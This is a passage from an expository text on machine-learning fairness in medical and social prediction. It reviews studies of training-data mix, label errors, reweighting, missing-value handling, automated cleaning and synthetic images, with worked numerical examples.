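error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the number from everyone. The exponents p and q set how quickly more records reduce the error, and δ is the error that would remain however much data were added. Chen and colleagues' learning curve had only one term that shrinks as data is added. Splitting that term in two accounts for the help a group gets from other people's records.

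Suppose infection raises everyone's temperature by the same amount, but one group has a slightly lower normal temperature. Any patient's record helps the model estimate the rise, but estimating the group's normal temperature requires records from that group. σ measures how much the model has to learn from the group's own records. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the prediction, σ is zero and the mix of groups in the training data makes no difference.

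If p and q are the same for every group, the mix with the lowest average error across the population gives group g this share of the training data:

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ σ²)^(1/(p+1))

γ_g is the group's share of the population, and the sum runs over all the groups. When σ is also the same for everyone, a minority's best share of the training data is larger than its share of the population. The table shows this for 1,000 training records and a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with p = 1 and σ² = 10. It counts only the first term of the error.

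| Minority's share of the records | Error, minority | Error, majority | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Each additional record from a group reduces that group's error by less than the one before. If a hospital has 100 minority records and 900 majority records, one more minority record therefore reduces the minority's error far more than one more majority record reduces the majority's. The difference is large enough that the minority record lowers the average error across all patients more, even though fewer patients benefit. So even a hospital that cared only about average error would have a reason to overrepresent the minority in its training data.

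The blood test example led to the opposite conclusion, because each group's records pulled the shared cutoff away from the other group's best value. The equation assumes that other groups' records never make predictions worse. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their own collection of skin images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

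### Varying the mix in five datasets

Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 percent in five datasets. The groups were animals and vehicles in photographs, older and younger dermatology patients, history and fantasy books, online students with more and less education, and women and men in census data. None of the comparisons involved race.

Overall error hardly changed across the middle range of mixes, but the error for each group often changed a lot. A developer can therefore choose between mixes that are about equally good on average but favour different groups. In the two image datasets, overall error rose sharply when one group was nearly absent, such as when fewer than a fifth of the skin images came from patients aged 55 or over.

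The fitted curves also suggest that adding records from a group helps some groups much more than others. Doubling the number of animal photographs would cut the first term of the error for animals by about 28%, while doubling the number of women in the census data would cut that term for women by about 1%. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the estimates literally, because quite different values can fit the same data.

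They also tested whether they could use a small pilot sample to choose which mix of data to collect. They estimated the curves from 2,500 reviews of each genre of book and chose the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-off genre. This mix gave that genre a lower error than equal numbers or the population's proportions did, without raising the overall error. But when they planned a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A hospital that relied on a single pilot could easily collect data from a poor mix of patients.

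### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of removing a group's members from the training data and mislabeling them. They used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In one set of experiments, they randomly removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label was one that usually benefits the person, such as good credit, no rearrest, or a disease that needs treatment. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

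The table shows the gap in true positive rates in percentage points. A positive number means that the model found a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases. The results for tabular data come from logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
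|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No rearrest, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low crime, non-White communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, non-White people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
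| Skin tumour, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of a group from the training data changed no gap by more than three points. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in two cases. It rose from 8 points to 21 for women's incomes in the Adult dataset, and from 1 to 6 for women's chest X-rays. A fifth of the women in Adult were enough for the model to learn most of what it needed about women's incomes. Adult records each person's role in the family, and a model trained only on men has no examples of wives. It therefore cannot learn that wives, like husbands, are more likely than single people to have high incomes, which may account for some of the increase.

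Leaving unmarried people out of the training data narrowed the gap for them from 36 points to 29. About 45% of the married people had high incomes, compared with 7% of the unmarried, so a model trained only on married people probably predicted high incomes more readily for everyone. That model identified 37% of the unmarried high earners, up from 29% when the training data included unmarried people.

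Wrong labels did more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult dataset, the model correctly identified 40% of high-earning women instead of 53%, while the figure for men stayed at 61%. The gap between men and women was as large as if the training data had contained no women.

The gap between two groups can stay about the same even when both are worse off. After the researchers mislabelled every Black defendant who had stayed out of trouble, the gap was 15 points, slightly smaller than before. But the model now correctly identified only 7% of Black defendants who stayed out of trouble, down from 68%, and 22% of their White counterparts, down from 85%. The features in that dataset predict race poorly, so the model became more likely to predict trouble for defendants of either race.

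By contrast, a patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from the chest X-rays, and there the wrong labels mainly harmed predictions for women. To test whether such predictability matters, the researchers removed the features of the Adult data that best predicted sex, one at a time. As the remaining features became less predictive of sex, the wrong labels widened the gap less.

### When badly labelled people are worse than none

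Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of a high income, and income depends on education, age and occupation in the same way for both sexes. A model trained only on men will correctly give her a score of 0.6. If the developer then adds data on women, but a fifth of the high-earning women are wrongly labeled as low earners, a model that can distinguish women from men will give her 0.48 and classify her as a low earner. But if income depends on these features differently for women, training only on men will also cause errors. Whether to add the data on women depends on which would cause larger errors, the wrong labels or leaving women out.

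In six of Ceccon and colleagues' eight comparisons, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap than including it when a fifth of the positive labels were wrong. The paper concludes that omission can become preferable, but the evidence is fairly weak because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The difference for women's incomes was only one point. The largest difference was 13 points, for unmarried people, but 7 of those points were present even when all the labels were correct. The results are stronger evidence that including badly labelled records may not help a group at all.

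Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, well-labelled records of a disadvantaged group mainly to test models. They also urge developers not to use their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

The faults in these experiments were introduced artificially. Nobody knows whether real datasets more often lack 80% of a group or mislabel 20% of it, so the table cannot show which fault does more harm in practice. Random removal also leaves a representative sample of the group, whereas the people missing from real records, such as the families at the free clinic, may differ from those who appear. Most of the datasets were small tables, and the credit gap varied by about 13 points between runs, enough to hide a moderate effect. Only three comparisons were by race, and one of these compared communities instead of individuals.

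The gaps also measure how well predictions match each dataset's labels, so if the police arrested Black defendants more readily than White ones for the same conduct, the unchanged test data contain that error too.

### Conflicting results from chest X-rays

It can be difficult to tell whether balancing has worked, as research on chest X-rays shows. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained neural networks to recognise 14 lung and heart conditions. They used 112,120 images from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and checked the results on CheXpert, another large collection. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, keeping the size of the set and the number of cases of each disease fixed.

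When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal numbers. Training on equal numbers, however, worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. Raising women's share to half therefore improved predictions for women, but raising it further helped them little, and predictions for men were little worse when men's share fell to half.

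Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH data had as many as 184 images. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the models had a higher AUC for men than for women in the NIH data whatever the mix of men and women in the training data, even when every training image showed a woman. CheXpert showed the reverse pattern.

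The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they emphasise different comparisons. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly compared women's results across training sets with different proportions of women and men, while Weng and colleagues also examined whether women's results matched men's. A larger share of the data can improve a group's results without closing the gap. Weng and colleagues found that the proportions affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, and they note earlier evidence that simply balancing the data is still among the best ways to reduce these gaps.

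Weng and colleagues then looked for a cause that balancing could not remove. They considered breast tissue because its shadow can hide part of the lung even from a radiologist, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains. The gap remained after they cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. They also trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the models were trained on. The problem must therefore lie at least partly in the NIH test images or their labels.

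Errors in the labels are a plausible cause, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. It tended to record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the previous finding had been serious. When Weng and colleagues chose images with a recorded disease for every patient who had such images, instead of choosing at random, accuracy rose considerably, especially in the NIH data. They take this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong.

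Another possible cause is treatment visible in the image, such as the chest drain doctors often insert for a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung if the image showed no drain, so they had partly learned to recognise treated patients. If one sex's images show drains less often, the model will miss more cases in that sex, and giving that sex a larger share of the training data may not help.

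### When the mix matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025, since revised), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tried to explain why the results vary so much. They used datasets of chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured images of handwritten digits, and divided each one into groups in many ways, such as by sex, age, ethnicity, camera angle and source. They took models already trained on a random part of each dataset and adjusted them on new training sets of a fixed size, with a group's share varying from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

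For each division, they fitted a straight line to a group's accuracy at its eleven shares. In the three realistic datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the group goes from none of the training data to all of it. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether it had trained on many of them or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on no images from that source.

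The usual explanations did not account for these differences. Groups that were rare in the original training data did not reliably gain more from a larger share, and neither did groups for which the model was initially inaccurate. Patients with medical devices visible on their X-rays made up less than a fifth of the original data, but adding more of their X-rays did not improve the model's predictions for them.

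Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of a larger share depends on how the model represents each group. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer bases the prediction on those numbers. If the network gives similar numbers to men and women with the same disease, a last layer fitted only to men will also work for women. If the numbers differ, the last layer must also be fitted to some women to recognize the disease in them.

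The researchers first tested this idea on the digits, which the model had to classify as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the model represented red and green digits similarly. It separated digits above 5 from those below 5 about twice as much as it separated the two colours. As predicted, accuracy on green digits hardly depended on how many green digits were in the training data, but accuracy on digits above 5 fell sharply when the training data contained few of them.

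### What the theorem covers

Alloula and colleagues measure the separation using total variation distance. If, among patients with the disease, 60% of the women and 55% of the men have representations within a given range, the difference for that range is 0.05. The total variation distance is the largest such difference for any range. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

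Their theorem compares two models that have the same representation but whose last layers come from different mixes of the groups. If the total variation distance is at most ε, both among people with the condition and among people without it, then

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points. The theorem applies to yes-or-no predictions on a fixed set of test data when the last layer changes and the representation stays the same.

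The theorem is stated for plain accuracy, but then it holds only if the condition is equally common in both groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical representations, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill. A model that classifies everyone as ill and a model that classifies everyone as healthy are both right about half the people overall, but in the first group the former is 90% accurate and the latter 10%. The theorem does hold for balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate), which the researchers use in their experiments.

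The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a large separation does not prove that the mix will matter. The condition also keeps the gap between groups small. If the share of sick women whose representations fall in any given range is always within two percentage points of the share of sick men, the true positive rates for the two sexes cannot differ by more than two points. The theorem therefore cannot explain a large gap that persists whatever the mix, such as the one for unmarried people in the income data.

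Apart from the theorem, the evidence is experimental. Across the three realistic datasets, groups with more distinct representations tended to gain more from a larger share of the training data. This held when the researchers adjusted the whole network or trained it from scratch, though the correlation varied from 0.33 to 0.93. The effects were also bigger, with slopes up to ten times as steep as when only the last layer changed. The researchers also trained a model to make its representations of two groups more alike. The distance between them fell by about 13%, and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This fits the hypothesis, but the original slope was so small that there was little to reduce.

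### Checking before collecting more records

A hospital with a pretrained model could use this idea to decide which records to collect. It would run some existing images through the model and save the numbers that enter the last layer. It would then measure the distance between the groups' numbers, separately for patients with and without the disease, and compare it with the distance between two random halves of the data, because small samples make groups look more different than they are. In the skin data, the smallest group had 60 images, so its measured distance may be too large.

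Alloula and colleagues tried the method on two large models for reading X-rays, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. The models' representations differed most between images taken from different angles or with different procedures, and less between images of patients of different ages, ethnicities and sexes. Balancing the training data by angle or procedure improved accuracy for those groups by two or three percentage points on average, while balancing by race or sex had little effect.

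For these two models, a hospital would therefore do better to balance the types of image than the races of the patients. The finding may not hold for narrower racial groups, because the researchers compared broad categories such as White and non-White. It also concerns replacing one group's records with another's, so adding records without removing any could have a different effect. The check depends on correct diagnoses and group labels. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their results to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups.

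### How the model's design creates gaps

Sara Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model does not merely reflect its data. Two models trained on the same records can treat a group differently because their developers made different design choices.

One such choice is when to stop training. Developers often stop early, before the model begins to fit chance patterns in its data. But models learn common patterns before rare ones, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) explains, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for an underrepresented group than for others. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one person's record, can have a similar effect because the model may miss patterns that appear in only a few records.

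Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested the effect of compression, which makes a model small enough to run on a phone. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. They also produced compressed versions by removing 95% of the weights during training. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed unevenly.

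| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, men | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| False positive rate, women | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate, men | 63% | 68% |
| False negative rate, women | 19% | 27% |

The paper emphasises the first row, where the rate rose by half for men and by 6% for women, but the increase for men was only half a percentage point. The false negative rate rose more for women, the group with far more blond examples. The experiment therefore supports the claim that design affects groups unequally even when the data stay the same, but it only partly supports the claim that compression mostly harms the rarer group. The original networks missed 63% of blond men, so the largest gap existed before compression.

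Hooker adds that correcting the data is hard. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, a developer must know in advance which groups the model will harm and have complete, reliable group labels. Few developers have either that knowledge or those labels. Hooker argues that changing the model's design can be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data.

One reply is that the data are often easier to change than the model. A hospital that buys its software usually cannot redesign the network, but it may be able to adjust the model on records of its own patients. Rolf and colleagues' experiments offer some support. They compared changing the mix of records with changing the fitting method so that errors on underrepresented groups counted for more. Changing the mix affected accuracy more consistently. Changing the fitting method helped in the image datasets, mostly when one group was very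 small, but it had little effect on predictions about students and incomes and made predictions of book ratings worse.

But giving some errors more weight is only one way to change a model. Albanesi and Vamossy roughly halved the accuracy gap for minority borrowers by building a different model from credit files, without adding bank or rent records. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* points out that developers often cannot assemble a balanced database about people, because such databases reflect existing inequalities. These developers can still measure each group's errors before and after compressing a model or shortening its training, if the test data include enough members of each group.

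## Repairing the data already held

When a hospital cannot recruit more patients, its model's developers can still give some existing records more weight, fill in missing values, correct labels that look wrong or generate artificial records. Each method fixes only some faults, and none can recover information that nobody recorded.

### Giving a group more weight

Developers reweight a group by multiplying the penalty for errors on its records. In the blood test example, the best cutoff was 50 for the 900 majority patients and 40 for the 100 minority patients. Counting each minority record nine times moves the shared cutoff from 49 to 45, as equal numbers of patients would. Resampling has much the same effect. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a version in which every batch of training records contains the groups in equal numbers. Both methods require a group label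 on each training record.

Counting patients nine times does not add any patients, and anything unusual about one of them also counts nine times. For estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted records are only as informative as 360 equally weighted ones:

(900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 360

In a large neural network, weighting the records may change nothing. Such a network can fit every training record almost perfectly, which brings each penalty so close to zero that multiplying it by nine makes almost no difference. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* that weighted training of these networks will probably produce the same model as ordinary training, unless developers limit how closely the network can fit the data.

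### Training for the worst-off group

A related method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the highest error among the groups. At each step, it measures every group's error and gives more weight to the groups with high error. In the blood test example, this also gives a cutoff of 45, where both groups have an error of 25.

Group DRO works less well when noise makes one group harder to predict at any cutoff. Suppose this noise adds 30 to the loss for each minority patient. Group DRO then moves the cutoff to 43.5, where both groups have a loss of 42.25. Compared with a cutoff of 45, this lowers the minority's loss from 55 but raises the majority's from 25.

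Qiao and colleagues compared their own method, GSR, with several others on four standard datasets. The table shows accuracy for the worst-off group, where a group is a combination of a label and another trait, such as blond men or waterbirds photographed on land. GSR is in the last column.

| | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO | GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 74.9% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
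| Hair colour of celebrities | 46.9% | 84.3% | 88.9% | 87.0% |
| Logic of sentence pairs | 65.9% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| Abusive online comments | 55.6% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 71.7% |

These gains are large, but the first three datasets contain a known misleading shortcut, such as a water background that usually appears with waterbirds. Reweighting is well suited to reducing a model's reliance on such shortcuts. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. Helping the worst-off group also tends to lower average accuracy, as it did with GSR.

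GSR needs fewer group labels than Group DRO. It trains a network on most of the data, then refits only the last layer on records it had set aside. It gives more weight to the set-aside records that improve predictions for the worst-off group in a small, carefully labelled set. When the researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels in the set-aside records, accuracy for the worst-off group hardly fell, because the mislabelled minority records ended up with weights near zero. This protection depends on the small set being labelled correctly.

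Very small groups remain a problem for all these methods. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a set of scans with only five training examples of women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of cancer. It warns that on small datasets Group DRO can put nearly all the weight on one difficult group, and it adds a penalty that moves the weights back towards equal. A network can still memorise five scans without learning how the disease looks in other women, and reweighting those scans does not supply the missing information.

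### Filling in blanks

Developers can fill a blank with the most common value in the dataset, a value predicted from the person's other features, or the typical value among similar people. They can also enter a marker such as "unknown", so the model can learn what a blank usually means.

In the family history example, 100 of 1,000 people had a family history of the cancer, which doubled their risk from 4% to 8%. Suppose the clinic asks only half of the 1,000, chosen at random. If it fills the 500 blanks with "no", the most common answer, the model gives everyone without a recorded history a risk of 4.2%, as before. If the clinic also adds a marker showing which answers were blank, the model gives 4.4% to the people nobody asked and 4.0% to those who answered "no", and both figures match the real averages. But the marker does not identify which 50 of the people nobody asked have a family history.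 It can also become misleading if the reasons for blanks change, for instance because the clinic hires interpreters.

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, compared simple ways of handling missing values. They took three complete datasets, on German borrowers, American incomes and defendants scored by COMPAS, and removed half the values of one or two important features. In different versions, the chance of a value being removed was the same for everyone, depended on the person's group, or depended on the value itself. They then either deleted the incomplete records or filled the blanks with the most common value, a regression prediction or a value from similar people, and trained four kinds of model.

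Why values were missing made little difference to fairness. Where the method of handling them mattered, deleting incomplete records most often gave the smallest gaps between groups, and filling in the most common value or values from similar people gave the largest. Deletion reduced accuracy only slightly overall, though in the German data the fairer combinations tended to be less accurate.

This result may not carry over to a working hospital. The test records in the study were complete, but a real patient with a blank entry still needs a prediction, and the hospital cannot delete the patient. Deletion also becomes more costly when many features have blanks. Suppose a model uses 20 features, each blank for 5% of majority patients and 15% of minority patients, independently of the others. The share of records with no blanks is then

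majority: 0.95²⁰ = 36%

minority: 0.85²⁰ = 4%

Deletion would turn 1,000 minority records into about 39, so a problem of blank entries would become one of underrepresentation.

The way the researchers created the blanks may also have favoured deletion. None of their three rules made a blank depend directly on the outcome, and deleting people based only on their features need not distort the link between features and outcome. But in a hospital where doctors skip lactate tests for patients who look well, deletion would leave mostly sicker patients, and the model would overestimate risk.

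### Automated cleaning of five datasets

Companies that retrain their models as often as every night cannot check records by hand, so they use software to clean the data. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, tested the effect of automated cleaning on five datasets, two from censuses, two on credit and one on heart disease, with between 1,000 and 378,817 records each. They compared groups by sex, race and age.

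Guha and colleagues first checked whether problems in the data were more common in disadvantaged groups. Missing values were more common in those groups in four of the six comparisons between single groups. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that 17 features had uneven rates of missing values, and that the disadvantaged group had the higher rate in 14 of them. Outliers, which are unusually high or low values, followed no consistent pattern. In most comparisons, software flagged suspected label errors more often in the advantaged group.

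The errors may have been spread evenly across groups, or the software may have missed more of them in disadvantaged groups. Missing values are the only fault that software can count with certainty, and they were also the only fault whose frequency clearly differed between groups.

The researchers then repaired the data and trained 26,400 models of three kinds. They filled blanks with the average, the most common value or a marker, replaced outliers with typical values, and reversed suspect labels. For each combination of dataset, model and repair, they compared 100 models trained on repaired data with others trained on unrepaired data. When testing repairs to blanks, they trained the comparison models only on complete records.

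They used two measures of fairness. Equal opportunity compares groups' true positive rates, and predictive parity compares their precision, the share of selected people who are deserving. In these datasets, selection brings something people want, such as a loan or priority for treatment. The table shows how often a repair made a statistically significant difference.

| | Filling blanks | Replacing outliers | Reversing suspect labels |
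|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy better | 44% | 22% | 62% |
| Accuracy worse | 13% | 48% | 24% |
| Gap in true positive rates narrower | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Gap in true positive rates wider | 37% | 49% | 5% |
| Gap in precision narrower | 31% | 15% | 33% |
| Gap in precision wider | 22% | 24% | 48% |

Across both measures, cleaning widened the gap in 212 of 636 comparisons and narrowed it in 108. Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. However, 137 of the 212 harmful results came from replacing outliers. In the remaining comparisons, cleaning widened the gap 75 times and narrowed it 73 times. The evidence against replacing outliers is therefore much stronger than the evidence against cleaning in general.

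Replacing outliers does little good because many extreme values are correct and many errors look plausible. A rule that searches for extreme values would miss an oximeter reading of 93% for a patient whose true oxygen level is 90%. If some patients also had arterial tests, developers could estimate the oximeter's average error for each group and subtract it from that group's readings.

Compared with deletion, filling blanks improved accuracy more often than it harmed it, but it widened the gap in true positive rates more often than it narrowed it. This agrees with Bhatti and colleagues' finding that deletion often gives smaller gaps. The results also depended on how the researchers defined the groups. When they compared people advantaged in two ways with people disadvantaged in both, such as White men with Black women, filling blanks narrowed the gap in precision in 52% of cases and widened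 it in 6%.

Filling blanks in categorical features with a marker for missing values improved fairness in 27 cases, compared with 22 for other methods. In one census dataset, occupation is blank for children because the question does not apply to them, and a marker lets the model learn this.

In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, fault and measure, at least one repair did not reduce fairness. In 17 of the 40, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. A developer who tests several repairs separately for each group can therefore often avoid reducing fairness.

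### Why correcting labels can help one measure and hurt another

Reversing suspect labels usually narrowed the gap in true positive rates but often widened the gap in precision. Both can happen at a hypothetical bank where 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The training data records some of group B's good borrowers as defaulters, so the model approves too few applicants from that group. Correcting the labels makes it approve more of them.

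| | Approved | Approved and would repay | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before and after | 50 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| Group B, before | 10 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| Group B, after | 32 | 16 | 80% | 50% |

Twice as many good borrowers in group B now get loans, and the gap in true positive rates disappears. But 16 people in group B get loans they cannot repay, up from two, so a gap in precision opens. This gap comes from selecting more people in group B. Guha and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the corrected models selected fewer people from disadvantaged groups, but a wider gap in precision does not establish that.

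The study's main limitation is that nobody has a verified clean version of these datasets. The records do not identify people, so researchers cannot check them. When the software reversed a label, it may have corrected a mistake or created one. The researchers rightly did not change the test labels, but those labels may contain the same errors. The tests may therefore have understated the benefit of correct repairs.

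### A label correction method, step by step

Software usually finds suspect labels by training a model on the recorded labels and flagging records where the model's prediction differs from the label. Sulaiman and Roy propose a method, GFLC, that also takes account of similar records and fairness between groups.

1. Train a first model, and give each record a higher score the less certain the model is about it.
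2. Link each record to the ten most similar ones, with stronger links between closer matches. In two rounds, strengthen the links inside tight clusters and weaken those that join different clusters.
3. Raise a record's score for each linked record that has a different label, by an amount that depends on the strength of the link.
4. Raise the score further if reversing the label would make positive labels more equally common in the two groups.
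5. Work out how many labels must change to bring each group's share of positives within 5% of the overall share. Reverse that many, starting with the highest scores, and train the final model.

Disagreement with similar records counts for 60% of the score, and uncertainty and fairness for 20% each.

Sulaiman and Roy tested GFLC on a million applications for bank accounts, about 1.15% of them fraudulent. They added label errors only for applicants aged 50 and over. With error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the final model had an AUC of 0.874, 0.843 and 0.799 on clean test data. An earlier correction method reached 0.813, 0.783 and 0.752. Sulaiman and Roy do not report how well a model performs without any correction.

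The test also suited the method unusually well, because the researchers had shuffled the applicants' ages, which made true fraud equally common in both age groups, as step 5 assumes. When the true rates differ, step 5 can introduce errors. In the example of the two halves of a city, where 50 of 100 northern patients and 32 of 100 southern patients really had an infection, it would mark seven infected northerners as healthy and seven healthy southerners as infected.

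Even when the groups are truly alike, the rule can spread errors from one to the other. Reversing 5% of the older applicants' labels raises their recorded fraud rate from about 1% to 6%. The overall rate rises too, so step 5 marks some honest younger applicants as fraudsters to bring their group's rate closer to it.

### When unusual records look like errors

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive without a fever, 950 from the majority and 50 from a minority in which infection often causes no fever. Doctors correctly record infections in 19 of the majority patients and 30 of the minority patients. A model that cannot distinguish the groups gives all 1,000 a risk of 4.9%, so the software flags all 49 infections as suspicious. The minority makes up 5% of these patients but 61% of the flagged records. If the hospital reverses the flagged labels, it removes the only evidence that infection can occur without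 a fever.

Step 3 of GFLC carries the same risk. Sulaiman and Roy note that records from sparse minority clusters tend to have more links to records with different labels, so they get higher scores. *LEMoN* (2024), which introduces another detection tool, warns that such tools may flag legitimate but atypical examples from minority groups. It recommends that experts review flagged records before anyone removes them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that calibrating the model's scores helped detectors distinguish examples of rare outcomes from errors, but the experiment did not examine social groups.

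Detection can work well when errors are scattered. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that, on average, at least 93% of the labels its method flagged in three photograph collections were wrong. On clean data it flagged at most 1% of examples. Even that rate could do harm, because 1% of the hospital's 50,000 visits is 500, many more than the few dozen from the families who use the free clinic. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical imaging example in which further training on corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

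Errors that consistently go in one direction are harder to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of 400,000 document images with frequent, systematic labelling errors. A model trained on such labels learns the errors and becomes confident in them, so automatic detection fails and people have to review the documents. The same would happen if doctors regularly overlooked infections in one group. The software would find occasional typing mistakes and might flag as errors the few infections that a more careful doctor had recorded correctly.

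### Synthetic patients

Developers can also train a generator, a model that produces artificial records. For images, they often use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures that match a description, such as a chest X-ray of a woman with fluid around the lungs. If most patients with that condition in the training data are men, the generator may combine what it learned about the disease from men with what it learned about women's bodies from healthy women. This helps if the disease looks the same in both sexes, but if it looks different in women, the generator produces convincing but wrong images.

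In the best-known study, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained a generator and a diagnostic model on 201,055 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, then tested the diagnostic model on real images. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised the average AUC by 5.2% on images from a different source, the NIH, and narrowed the gap between the sexes there by 44.6%. On CheXpert, the gap between racial groups narrowed by 31.7%. The researchers could not test whether the racial gap also narrowed on the NIH images, because those had no race labels.

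In a second experiment, the training set of skin images included at most 100 from the underrepresented sex. Adding synthetic images raised the share of high-risk cancers the model found by 27.3% in patients similar to those in the training set and by 63.5% in Australian patients. But the generator's training data included unlabelled images from the Australian source, so extra real images may explain part of the gain. The chest X-ray generator had no such extra images. Ktena and colleagues stress that synthetic images should complement the collection of real data, not replace it.

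Newer studies mostly find smaller gains. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that adding synthetic chest X-rays to real ones raised the AUC by an average of 2.7% across five test datasets. Training first on synthetic images and then on real ones worked better than mixing them, provided there were at least 30,000 real images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares three generators. Diagnostic models trained on images from the best generator still missed disease in 40% of cases on real chest X-rays, compared with 44% and 46% for the other two.

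The order of training mattered even more in a study of COVID on chest scans. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well predictions agreed with the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the average score across ten groups defined by sex and age, and the lowest score among those groups.

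| Training data | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| All real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic images, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last result as a hundredfold saving in real data. But they trained their generator on 62,829 real images, which appear to include the test images. This overlap would inflate the results. A fair test would use patients whose images were not used to train the generator or the model being tested. The generator also had limited control over age. A separate model identified the intended age band in only about a third of the synthetic images, compared with a fifth expected by chance.

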